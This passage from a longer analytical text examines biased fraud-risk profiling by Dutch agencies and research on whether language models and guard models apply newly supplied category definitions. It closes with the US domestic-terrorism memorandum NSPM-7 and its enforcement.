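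The labels that did exist could mislead. Among students DUO had chosen to check, the younger ones were more likely to have an unlawful grant, just as the profile assumed. In the 2014 random sample, checks found unlawful use by only 1 of 139 students under 21, but by 13 of 248 older ones. An agency that tested its profile against its own checks would have seen it confirmed. (The 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, pointed the other way on age, so the true pattern is uncertain.)

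The 2017 sample also shows no sign that the profile worked for vocational students, since those it rated high risk misused the grant less often than the rest. Yet DUO's 2019 checks, on a population that was again mostly vocational, had a success rate of 35%. By then the staff's choices may have accounted for most of that success, though 2 cases out of 111 are too few to be sure.

DUO didn't always learn the truth even about the students it checked. In 2014, 375 checks ended without a result, for example because the student was out or refused the visit. Journalists also found sizeable problems with the home visits and interviews with neighbours on which DUO based its decisions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

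### Whom the profile and the staff picked

Ethnicity was not an input, and DUO held no data on it. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied grouped figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to compare students of Dutch origin with students of non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. In 2014:

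- the profile rated students of non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often
- staff picked them for a check 6.2 times as often
- they were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong

The profile had this effect because lower vocational education and living near one's parents are both more common among students of non-European background. Staff then widened the gap by the way they selected from the students rated high risk, picking those of non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that the instructions, including the exemption for student houses, could be responsible. But DUO didn't change the profile even though, according to the official report that Erasmus Magazine describes, the pattern had been known since 2010, when staff mainly selected vocational students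 "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name".

One comparison is more favourable to DUO. If the last two ratios both refer to all grant recipients in each group, a check on a student of non-European background was only about half as likely to find nothing wrong as a check on a student of Dutch origin. Misuse may have been more common among students of non-European background, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit concluded that the random samples were too small to determine whether misuse was more common. It describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which heavy checking of one group uncovers many cases there while similar cases elsewhere go unnoticed.

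Selective labels limited the auditors too. Holstege and colleagues had outcomes for only 3,179 students from 2014, so they tested whom the profile flagged rather than whether the flags were correct. Their software looked for clusters of students that the profile treated differently, without using data on ethnicity. In one cluster the profile rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. Outside testers could use this method to find suspicious patterns when privacy law prevents them from getting ethnic data.

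DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO of the risk of bias. Nobody can challenge a hidden category, but in this case the effect of the public criteria became clear only when someone counted who was affected.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

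Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid the failures of earlier systems. The city chose a model whose calculations people can inspect, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year, investigate fewer people and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

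Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. An investigation could end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork, so the label covered much more than fraud.

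More than half the training files carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. This matters for the threshold, which the city set at a score of 0.56. Suppose the score was an accurate probability for data in which half the cases were investigation-worthy. For a population in which only 7% are, the same evidence gives odds of

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

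or a probability of about 9%. The model would then flag some applicants who had a 91% chance of not needing investigation. This calculation assumes that the training files differed from ordinary applications only in their share of positive cases, which selective labels make doubtful.

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model, before the city corrected it for bias:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
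|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Improving one measure can worsen another when the groups differ in the share of members who are investigation-worthy. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled investigation-worthy.

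But the last three measures are all calculated as if the label were correct. If staff were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the model's flags on them would count as correct, and the model would appear fairer to them than it was.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants who weren't, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and the label. On earlier applications, the model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the reweighting didn't change any of the labels.

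In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. A few months later he told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

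It's unclear how much the label contributed to the failure. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part because there were so few applications. The project's manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model. The city's safeguards stopped a poor system before it was used more widely, but they couldn't fix the label, because the tests used staff judgements of what was worth investigating as the right answers.

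A 15-member council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. In its public description of the system, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes claims, made before the pilot results, that it treats groups more equally and chooses cases better than staff do.

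### Rotterdam's 315 variables

Rotterdam's model, which the consulting firm Accenture built, scored welfare recipients from about 2018 to 2021. It learned from known fraud cases, and the city investigated roughly the 10% of people with the highest scores. Its 315 variables included caseworkers' opinions of a person's perseverance and ability to cope with setbacks. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, list the relative importance of some of them:

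| Variable | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.0 | No |
| Days since the city required the person to learn Dutch | 15.2 | Yes |
| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.8 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
| Mother's age at the birth of her first child | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.9 | Yes |

Hardly any of the variables describe conduct that could amount to fraud. The researchers found no data on how much benefit a person had received or whether the person met the legal conditions for it, though an auditor would probably check these first.

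One account traces these categories to Dutch welfare history. From the 1970s and 1980s, policy increasingly tied benefits to efforts to find work, and people who couldn't comply came under suspicion. Publicly funded research in the 1970s had linked Surinamese and Antillean family life with single motherhood and dependence on welfare. On this account, officials had long paid special attention to the family lives of migrant mothers, and the model learned from the resulting cases.

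The explanation is plausible, but a resemblance between old ideas and new variables doesn't prove that one caused the other. An importance figure also measures only how much a variable affected the scores, not whether it raised or lowered them. Lighthouse Reports provided better evidence in an earlier investigation by running test profiles through the model. Non-Dutch mothers with money problems were among those who scored highest, and being young and speaking little Dutch raised their scores further.

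Van Schie and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that Rotterdam could have noticed the problem before launch by reading its own list of variables. The city could have asked why a medical exemption should count as a sign of fraud without any outcome data. The list also shows the limits of the 2021 clean-up, which removed sex as a variable but kept the mother's age at her first child's birth. That variable still identifies women if the city recorded it only for mothers. The city's internal documents put the model's accuracy at "little better than random sampling", so the people it flagged bore the burden of investigation for very little public benefit.

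### The case for scoring claimants

Public money does go to people who aren't entitled to it. By DUO's own estimate, unlawful use of the student grant fell by €30 million between 2011 and 2014, when the agency gained more resources for checks. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the profile from that of having inspectors at all.

Targeting can also spare honest people from checks, because an agency that gives it up has to check many more people or accept more losses. At the rate in the 2014 random sample, DUO would have needed about 34,000 random checks to find the 1,238 cases it found with 3,179 targeted checks. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home.

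Human judgement is not neutral either. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It went back to relying on them after cancelling Smart Check. At DUO, the staff's choices added more to the ethnic gap than the formula did. Auditors could recalculate every score from the published tables but had trouble finding out how staff had made their choices.

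A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommends that public services stop using data-driven profiling altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. But Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

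An agency that keeps its profile needs better labels, and Algorithm Audit recommends a larger random sample. Finding 100 cases of unlawful use at random would take about 2,800 checks, nearly as many as DUO made in all of 2014. About 2,700 of those checks would be on students who had done nothing wrong. The agency would then have a fair picture of who receives money unlawfully, but it would still have to find out why each of the 100 students had claimed the grant before it knew who had committed fraud.

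## Do models follow the definition they are given?

A welfare agency that has been treating honest mistakes as fraud can redefine fraud to require intent to deceive. If it uses a language model, it can add the new definition to the prompt the same day. This will make a difference to claimants only if the model applies that definition instead of the meaning of "fraud" it learned in training.

An ordinary accuracy test is poor at showing which of the two happened. Suppose the new definition changes the correct label for 3 claims in every 100. A model that kept using the old definition, and made no other mistakes, would still label 97% of claims correctly, but its errors would all affect people the agency had meant to stop accusing. To measure whether a model follows the new definition, researchers need cases that the old and new definitions label differently.

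### Attaching definitions to the wrong labels

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) created such cases by scrambling codebooks, the written rules political scientists use to sort texts. One codebook divides American news reports of protests into eight types, such as rallies and marches. Another divides reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, and a third divides sentences from party manifestos into 49 policy positions. People had already labelled all the texts under the normal rules.

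The audit works like this:

1. The researchers attach every definition to a different label without changing the definition's wording. The definition of a march might now appear under "rally".
2. They give the model the altered codebook and a text, and ask for a single label.
3. They compare the answer with the label people had given. If people had called the event a march and the model answers "rally", it has followed the new definition. If it answers "march", it has kept the original meaning. Any other valid label counts as neither.

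They tried ten rearrangements on 1,000 texts from each dataset. These are the average results for Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023:

| | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning | Neither | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

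Random guessing among the eight protest labels would have matched the new definition 12.5% of the time, so Mistral's 10.75% is no evidence that it used the new definitions. With twelve kinds of political violence, random guessing would have matched 8.3%. The altered codebook did affect the answers there, but it mostly caused confusion, since nearly two thirds of them matched neither the original meaning nor the new one. Some of those answers were ordinary mistakes, because Mistral scored only about 55 out of 100 on the Pakistani reports even with the correct codebook.

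Llama-3.3-70B, about ten times the size, did somewhat better. It followed the new definition in 24.5% of cases for both protests and political violence, and kept the original meaning in 57% and 45% respectively. It never followed the new definition on the manifestos. This run was smaller, with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

It's debatable how much this counts against a model, since a person handed a codebook that defined "march" as a sit-in might suspect a printing error and use the word's normal meaning. But an institution that gives a familiar word an unfamiliar legal meaning needs a model to apply that meaning instead of the usual one.

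Fonseca and Cohen (2023) had noticed the problem earlier. In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, they shuffled the definitions of categories used to label sentences from scientific papers and company reports. The two smallest Llama 2 models gave much the same answers whether the definitions were right or shuffled. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 changed their answers to fit the shuffled definitions, though not consistently. GPT-3.5 followed the definition of a "result" about half the time when it was attached to the label "background", but only 7% of the time when it was attached to "conclusion". The researchers suspected that labels with similar meanings are harder to swap. If so, it would also be harder to make a model keep "extremist" and "terrorist" apart.

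Fonseca and Cohen replaced the real category names with invented words such as "Snizzlewump" but kept the definitions. The largest models, those with at least 70 billion parameters, did about as well as they had with the real names. Models therefore seem to have less trouble reading a definition than setting aside what its label already means.

### What training on old labels does

An institution unhappy with a model's accuracy will often fine-tune it, or train it further on the institution's own labelled cases. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on between about 4,700 and 21,000 human-labelled texts per dataset, then repeated the audit.

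Training made both models more accurate on all three datasets with the normal codebook, which is the usual measure. But with the scrambled codebook, they kept the original meanings of the labels more often than before training, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Their adherence to the new definitions fell by 3 to 4 points for protests and changed by less than 2 points for the other two datasets. Mistral shifted most toward the original meanings on political violence, where its agreement with the original labels rose by 29.4 points and its adherence to the new definitions fell by 0.2 points.

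The models had become better at reproducing past decisions but no better at interpreting the rule. This matters little if those decisions were sound and the rule stays the same. But if an agency has just changed the rule because the decisions were unsound, the improvement makes the old category harder to remove.

### Swapping "assassination" and "terrorism"

Operators can also improve a model's answers without retraining it, by using software that searches the archive for the labelled cases most similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt. On the Pakistani reports, 20 such examples raised Mistral's F1 score, a weighted average across the categories, from 54.8 to 77.4 out of 100. Most of that gain came from the labels on the examples. A program that took a vote among those 20 labels, without a language model, scored 76.0.

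Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the Pakistani data, "assassination" and "terrorism", to see what happens when examples and definitions conflict. After the swap, the definition of assassination appears under the label "terrorism". If people had labelled a report of a gunman shooting a politician "assassination", a model that follows the codebook should now answer "terrorism". The researchers could swap the labels in the definitions, the examples, or both.

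| Definitions in the prompt | Examples in the prompt | Correct answer follows | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original meaning | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Exchanged | None | New meaning | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Exchanged | Original | New meaning | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| Exchanged | Exchanged | New meaning | 73.9 | 79.3 |

About half the reports belonged to one of the two categories, so a model that ignored the exchange but made no other mistakes would score about 49. Llama scored 56.2 when it had only the exchanged definitions, so it must have followed them at least some of the time. Adding 20 examples with the old labels, which had helped it under the original definitions, led it away from the exchanged ones and lowered its score to 39.2. When the examples had the new labels too, both models did almost as well as they had under the original definitions.

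Correct definitions did little to stop the models from following wrong examples. When the researchers swapped the labels on the examples but left the codebook unchanged, Mistral switched 65% of the reports it had previously put in one of the two categories to the other, and Llama switched 79%. Without a codebook in the prompt, the figures were 70% and 89%.

An institution that puts a written policy in the prompt can therefore avoid relabelling old cases only if the prompt contains none of them. Suppose a platform's software adds examples to the prompt from an archive of posts that reviewers removed for calling a designated person "shaheed". If the platform stopped presuming that the word was praise, many of those examples would be wrongly labelled. A model shown 20 of them alongside the new policy might well keep removing neutral news reports.

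Giving the category a neutral name may help a model follow its definition. When Mishra and colleagues replaced familiar label names with plain identifiers but left the conflicting examples in the prompt, Mistral's score under the new meaning rose from 22.1 to 48.0 where "protest" and "rally" had been swapped. For assassination and terrorism it rose by only 3 points, so renaming is easy to try but not guaranteed to help.

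### Widening and narrowing a definition

Institutions change what a label covers more often than they swap two labels. The hypothetical firm, for example, extended "insider threat" from data theft to speaking to reporters. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports an experiment closer to this kind of change.

Nine language models classified 1,000 messages from each of five datasets of toxic or hateful content, drawn from social media, a news site, a forum and online games. Each dataset has its own definition of the content it covers. The models first worked from only the name of the category, such as "toxic" or "hateful". They then classified the messages again with the dataset's own definition, with four solved examples, with both, and with definitions borrowed from other datasets.

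The right definition helped only a little, raising average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. The added instructions and examples corrected 34.8% of the mistakes the models made when they had only the category name. This share ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, the smaller of the two models.

The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Errors made at a confidence between 60 and 70 were corrected most often, at 51.8%, compared with 20.8% of errors made above 90. In a separate test, the researchers tried to correct errors over three turns, first adding examples, then giving the definition, and then asking the model to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones.

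Some uncorrected errors are not evidence that a model ignored the definition it was given. An answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label, and some labels don't fit their own dataset's definition. Other messages were single words from a game, such as "noob", and no definition could supply the missing context.

The borrowed definitions include a narrow one of hate speech, which requires an attack on someone's race, religion, gender or a similar characteristic, and a broad one of gaming toxicity, which covers any disruptive behaviour. The table shows how far each definition led the models to flag too few or too many messages, averaged across models and datasets.

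| Definition supplied | Under- or over-flagging (percentage points) | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from a Twitter dataset | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from a Fox News dataset | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Toxicity, from the GameTox dataset | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| Offensive language | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
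| General toxicity | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models responded to the definitions. The share of messages flagged differed by about 25 points between the most and least inclusive definitions. If each message came from a different person, that would be roughly 250 more people flagged per thousand. On comments from the Fox News site, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. Changing the definition mattered more than changing the model, which made a difference of about 5 points on average.

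An operator can get some warning of a poor fit before labelling anything. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used software to measure how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Similarity accounts for only about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy, so the comparison is useful for choosing between models but can't replace a test on real cases.

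### Confidence under the wrong definition

The models' average confidence was 87.0% when they had only the category name and stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% whichever definition they received. It was highest with a narrow definition taken from another dataset. In every condition, the models were more confident than their accuracy justified.

Casanova and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, but they also give a more forgiving explanation, which seems right. A stated confidence of 90 may mean that the message fits the definition in the prompt. The model cannot detect that the operator pasted in the wrong definition, so its stated confidence does not measure whether the message fits the right one. The experiment also used only confidence scores that the models wrote out, and the internal probabilities that some classifiers use might behave differently.

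Either way, a model's confidence is a poor safeguard against a bad category. Many institutions send a case to a person only when the model is unsure. If the food manufacturer's rule against "disloyalty" covers an email to the food inspector, the model can be highly confident that the email breaks the rule, and then no one who might object will review it.

Models can detect some defective instructions. When Fonseca and Cohen gave models invented labels with no definitions, GPT-3.5 declined to classify 58% of the scientific sentences, while the open models always chose one of the meaningless labels. But an overbroad definition of disloyalty is meaningful, so it gives a model no such reason to decline.

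### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Models seem to keep applying the old meanings of labels when a codebook is scrambled, but readily apply a new definition when it is borrowed from elsewhere. The tasks differ enough to explain most of this. In the codebook audit, a model has to label an assassination "terrorism" while "assassination" is still on the list of permitted answers. With toxic messages, it only has to answer yes or no, and the borrowed definition overlaps with how it already classified toxicity, so it can satisfy much of the new definition by flagging slightly more or fewer messages.

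Mishra and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their audit tests how models handle exchanged meanings, not new boundaries. Real policy changes usually move a boundary, so the toxicity results are a better guide to the effect the definition in the prompt will have. The codebook results are still a reason for caution about fine-tuning and old examples, which an operator may leave in place whatever kind of change it makes.

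The toxicity averages also show only how many messages the models flagged, not whether they changed their decisions on the right ones. If the food manufacturer exempts complaints to regulators and the number of flagged emails falls by 50 a month, the model may have applied the exemption. Or it may have become more lenient overall because the policy was longer and more careful, and stopped flagging 30 complaints and 20 thefts.

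Melis and colleagues, whose collection of hate-speech definitions showed how much they vary, also tested definitions as prompts, and their results suggest that both things can happen. They used three small models and three datasets. One dataset, HateCheck, sorts its test posts by what makes them difficult, so it can show which posts a clause affects. The researchers gave Mistral-7B a definition with one of two extra clauses:

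- A clause exempting attacks on someone's personality or opinions left it with errors on 23.3% of harmless posts that look hateful, and on 29.2% of hateful posts spelled with substituted characters.
- A clause adding irony and coded language left it with errors on 28.4% of the harmless posts and 19.8% of the disguised hateful ones.

Each clause helped with the posts it was about. But the exemption concerned personality and opinions, so it shouldn't have made the model miss slurs with numbers in place of letters. It seems to have made the model more lenient in general.

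Giving a model a correct definition sometimes lowered its score. On HateCheck, Llama 3 scored 84.8 out of 100 with no definition and 76.7 with the dataset's own definition. The researchers suspect that the dataset was in its training data, in which case the first score partly reflects memorisation. Mistral also lost 3.5 points, while Flan-T5, an older model, gained almost 4. Llama 3, the best of the three on this test, still misclassified 94% of the posts that quote hateful language to condemn it. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations expressly allows condemnation, but a model with this weakness would remove such posts anyway.

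### Guard models trained on changing policies

A model fine-tuned on a single codebook can succeed without using the codebook's text, because the definitions never change between examples. Several developers have instead trained guard models on thousands of different policies, so that a model has to use the policy it is given to do well.

For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Most of the rules are about business, such as not giving discounts or accepting returns only within 60 days. Their test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with its own policy, and none of the test's rules appears in the training data. Some policies forbid things that usual safety rules would allow, while others allow things that those rules might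 forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

Guard models with a fixed taxonomy did badly on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 13.1 out of 100 and WildGuard 20.9, although both averaged over 70 on conventional tests of harmful content. DynaGuard's largest version scored 73.1 on DynaBench, and GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, scored 70.1.

A further experiment shows that the choice of training data accounts for much of the difference. The researchers took one small model, Qwen3-4B, and trained copies of it on different material:

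| Training data | DynaBench (new policies) | WildGuard test (conventional harms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Conventional harm categories | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Varied policies | 75.4 | 68.0 |

Training on fixed categories nearly doubled the model's score on those categories but barely improved its ability to follow a new policy. The copy trained on varied policies learned to follow new ones, and it also improved a good deal on conventional harms, which its training policies had not covered. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to tie a model to old categories, provided that the correct answers in training change when the policy does.

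*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, applies the same idea to images as well as text. The developers took content with a known label and edited the policy, for example by adding an exemption or broadening a rule. They then relabeled the content under the edited policy, so the same post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another.

Their model begins with a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and then reasons through the rules. They also found that after the first stage of training, the reasoning could justify the verdict instead of checking it. In the next stage, they rewarded the final answer but excluded the first word from the update, to make it easier for the model to reverse its verdict.

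SingGuard's default taxonomy has more than 80 detailed risk types, and "politically sensitive content" is one of its main headings, alongside sexual content and real-world crime. Operators can drop the heading, narrow it or write their own rules. In tests where the policy changed, the model's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. About one answer in four was still wrong, so an operator who switches off the political category shouldn't assume that the model will stop flagging political posts. The operator could check by running a few hundred of them through the model.

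*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that checks what an AI agent has done, such as sending a file, against a policy of up to 100 rules. The training data includes pairs in which either the policy or the agent's actions change while the other stays the same. The paper compares the model with others on DynaBench and on a new test, AdaptiveSafety, which has 500 records that comply with the policy and 500 that violate it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

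| Model | Accuracy, DynaBench | Accuracy, AdaptiveSafety | Compliant records wrongly flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% | 208 of 500 | 31 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9% | 72.1% | 106 of 500 | 173 of 500 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% | 224 of 500 | 135 of 500 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% | 16 of 500 | 89 of 500 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 50.1% | 57.3% | 72 of 500 | 355 of 500 |
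| Qwen3Guard-8B | 51.9% | 58.9% | 42 of 500 | 369 of 500 |

A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on either test. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which lets operators rewrite its categories while it runs, did little better, partly because 139 of its answers on AdaptiveSafety were unusable. A model that lets operators supply a new definition may therefore still apply it poorly.

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did much better on their own developers' test than on the other's. DynaGuard's accuracy fell by 16 points on AdaptiveSafety, and AdaGuard's fell by 13 on DynaBench. Both had learned something about following policies in general, but also about the kind of policy their developers wrote. An agency that reads only the developer's own figures will probably expect too much of the model.

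The models also make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 missed few violations but wrongly flagged 42% of compliant records, while AdaGuard wrongly flagged 3% and missed 18% of violations. That difference matters more than overall accuracy for an employer investigating its own staff.

A correct flag may also cite the wrong rule. AdaGuard-8B correctly judged whether there was a violation in 89.5% of the AdaptiveSafety cases, but it identified exactly the right set of rules in only 77.1%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 76.1% and 52.7%. An employee who appeals a flag could have to answer an accusation under a rule that nobody had good reason to think they had broken.

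### How far the results apply to current models

Most of these models are small, old or both. Mishra and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compressed the ones in the example experiments to save memory. The newest of the nine models Casanova and colleagues used dates from early 2025. Neither team tested a frontier model from 2026, so Mistral-7B's 10.75% adherence is very weak evidence of how the best current models would handle a scrambled codebook.

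Models appear to be getting better at following the definitions they are given. On DynaBench, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 70.1 in tests by Hoover and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 had 81.3 in tests by Feng and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5.2 also identified exactly the right rules in 83% of the DynaBench cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had done much worse at getting several policies right at once, though on a different test.

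Old and small models still matter, because they are the ones an institution can afford to run on every email or post.

The policies in these tests are also easier to apply than most threat categories. When several people checked a sample of 25 DynaBench conversations, they agreed on every one. Whether a chatbot offered a discount is a question of fact. The two linguists who labelled radical posts in English agreed far less often. A model that reliably enforces a rule on discounts may be much less reliable with a rule on extremism, and this would be harder to detect because the people checking its answers would disagree with each other.

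### Changing a category in practice

An institution that changes a definition runs two opposite risks. The model may keep flagging people under the old definition because it remains in the model's training, the archive of examples or a supplier's default taxonomy. Or the model may apply the new definition immediately and with full confidence, even though it is a mistake.

The welfare agency in the opening example could test for the first risk by looking only at claims whose correct label has changed. If these make up 3% of all claims, it would have to relabel about 6,700 random claims to find 200 of them. It would be less work to take a few dozen old fraud cases and edit one fact in each, so that the claimant misread the form instead of lying deliberately. A model that still labels the edited cases as fraud is using the old definition, even if it is accurate on all other claims.

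That test can't detect the second risk because it treats the new definition as correct. If the food manufacturer broadened its rule from stealing recipes to "disloyalty", it would learn more by running both definitions on the same month of past emails and having a person read the emails whose label changed, before taking action against anyone. If no labels changed, the model might not be applying the new rule. If 300 changed, and most of those emails were complaints about rats and unpaid overtime, the manager who wrote the definition would see that it covered such complaints.

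## Can courts and oversight bodies correct a category that has been stretched?

A manager who sees that a rule against "disloyalty" covers complaints about rats can narrow the rule or keep it. If the manager likes the result, only someone with power over the firm can change the rule. People who want institutions to set their own threat categories rely on courts, legislatures and oversight bodies to correct a category that has been stretched. In several recent cases, those bodies acted only after somebody leaked the category or sued over it.

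### The US memorandum on domestic terrorism

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It orders the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate and disrupt people and groups engaged in political violence and intimidation, and those who fund them. It also directs the Treasury to trace the money and the tax agency to ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence, even indirectly.

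American law already defines domestic terrorism as, roughly, a crime that endangers human life and appears intended to intimidate civilians or coerce the government. The memorandum uses this definition in one place, where it lets the attorney general recommend that the president designate a group as a domestic terrorist organisation. Elsewhere it is looser, and its examples of "politically motivated terrorist acts" include not only assault and rioting but also trespass, civil disorder and organised doxing (publishing people's private details so that others will harass them). A sit-in at a senator's office, for example, is trespass but seldom endangers anyone's life.

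The memorandum groups the violence under "anti-fascism" and names several "common threads" behind it:

- anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity
- support for overthrowing the US government
- extremism on migration, race and gender
- hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality

The attorney general must also identify "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" to guide investigators. None of this makes a belief illegal, but treating hatred of capitalism as a warning sign would flag mostly harmless people, as would treating a job search as a sign of data theft.

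The government bases its case on real attacks. Besides Kirk's murder, the memorandum cites the killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on Trump's life, an attempt on the life of a Supreme Court justice, and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before it was issued. It argues that organised campaigns are behind such violence and that police should break them up before anyone dies. Tracing funding is an ordinary way to fight organised crime, and the memorandum lists existing crimes to prioritise and requires agencies to stay within the law. Its statistics are less persuasive, because it reports a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers without saying how many attacks there were.

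In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (2025). According to FIRE, a free-speech group, it gave law enforcement agencies 14 days to search their files for intelligence on "Antifa", a loose network of anti-fascist activists, and give it to the FBI. The FBI then had to list groups whose acts "may constitute domestic terrorism" and report within 30 days, according to the Bloomberg Law article *Bondi Orders FBI Extremism Intelligence Review with Antifa Focus* (2025). Bondi also offered cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of such groups' leaders.

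By July 2026, Melinda Haas was describing the memorandum on the site Techdirt as the "legal engine" of a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Free Press, describes officials watching people who handed out leaflets about legal rights or texted each other about immigration officers' locations. It also says the government added opponents of data centres to its list of threats as "anti-technology extremists".

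Some of the cases involve serious violence. One of Jindia and Benavidez's two main examples is from the Prairieland detention centre in Texas, where someone shot a police officer during a protest in July 2025. Nobody disputes that the shooting was a crime, but it is harder to decide which other acts and people should be classed as terrorism.

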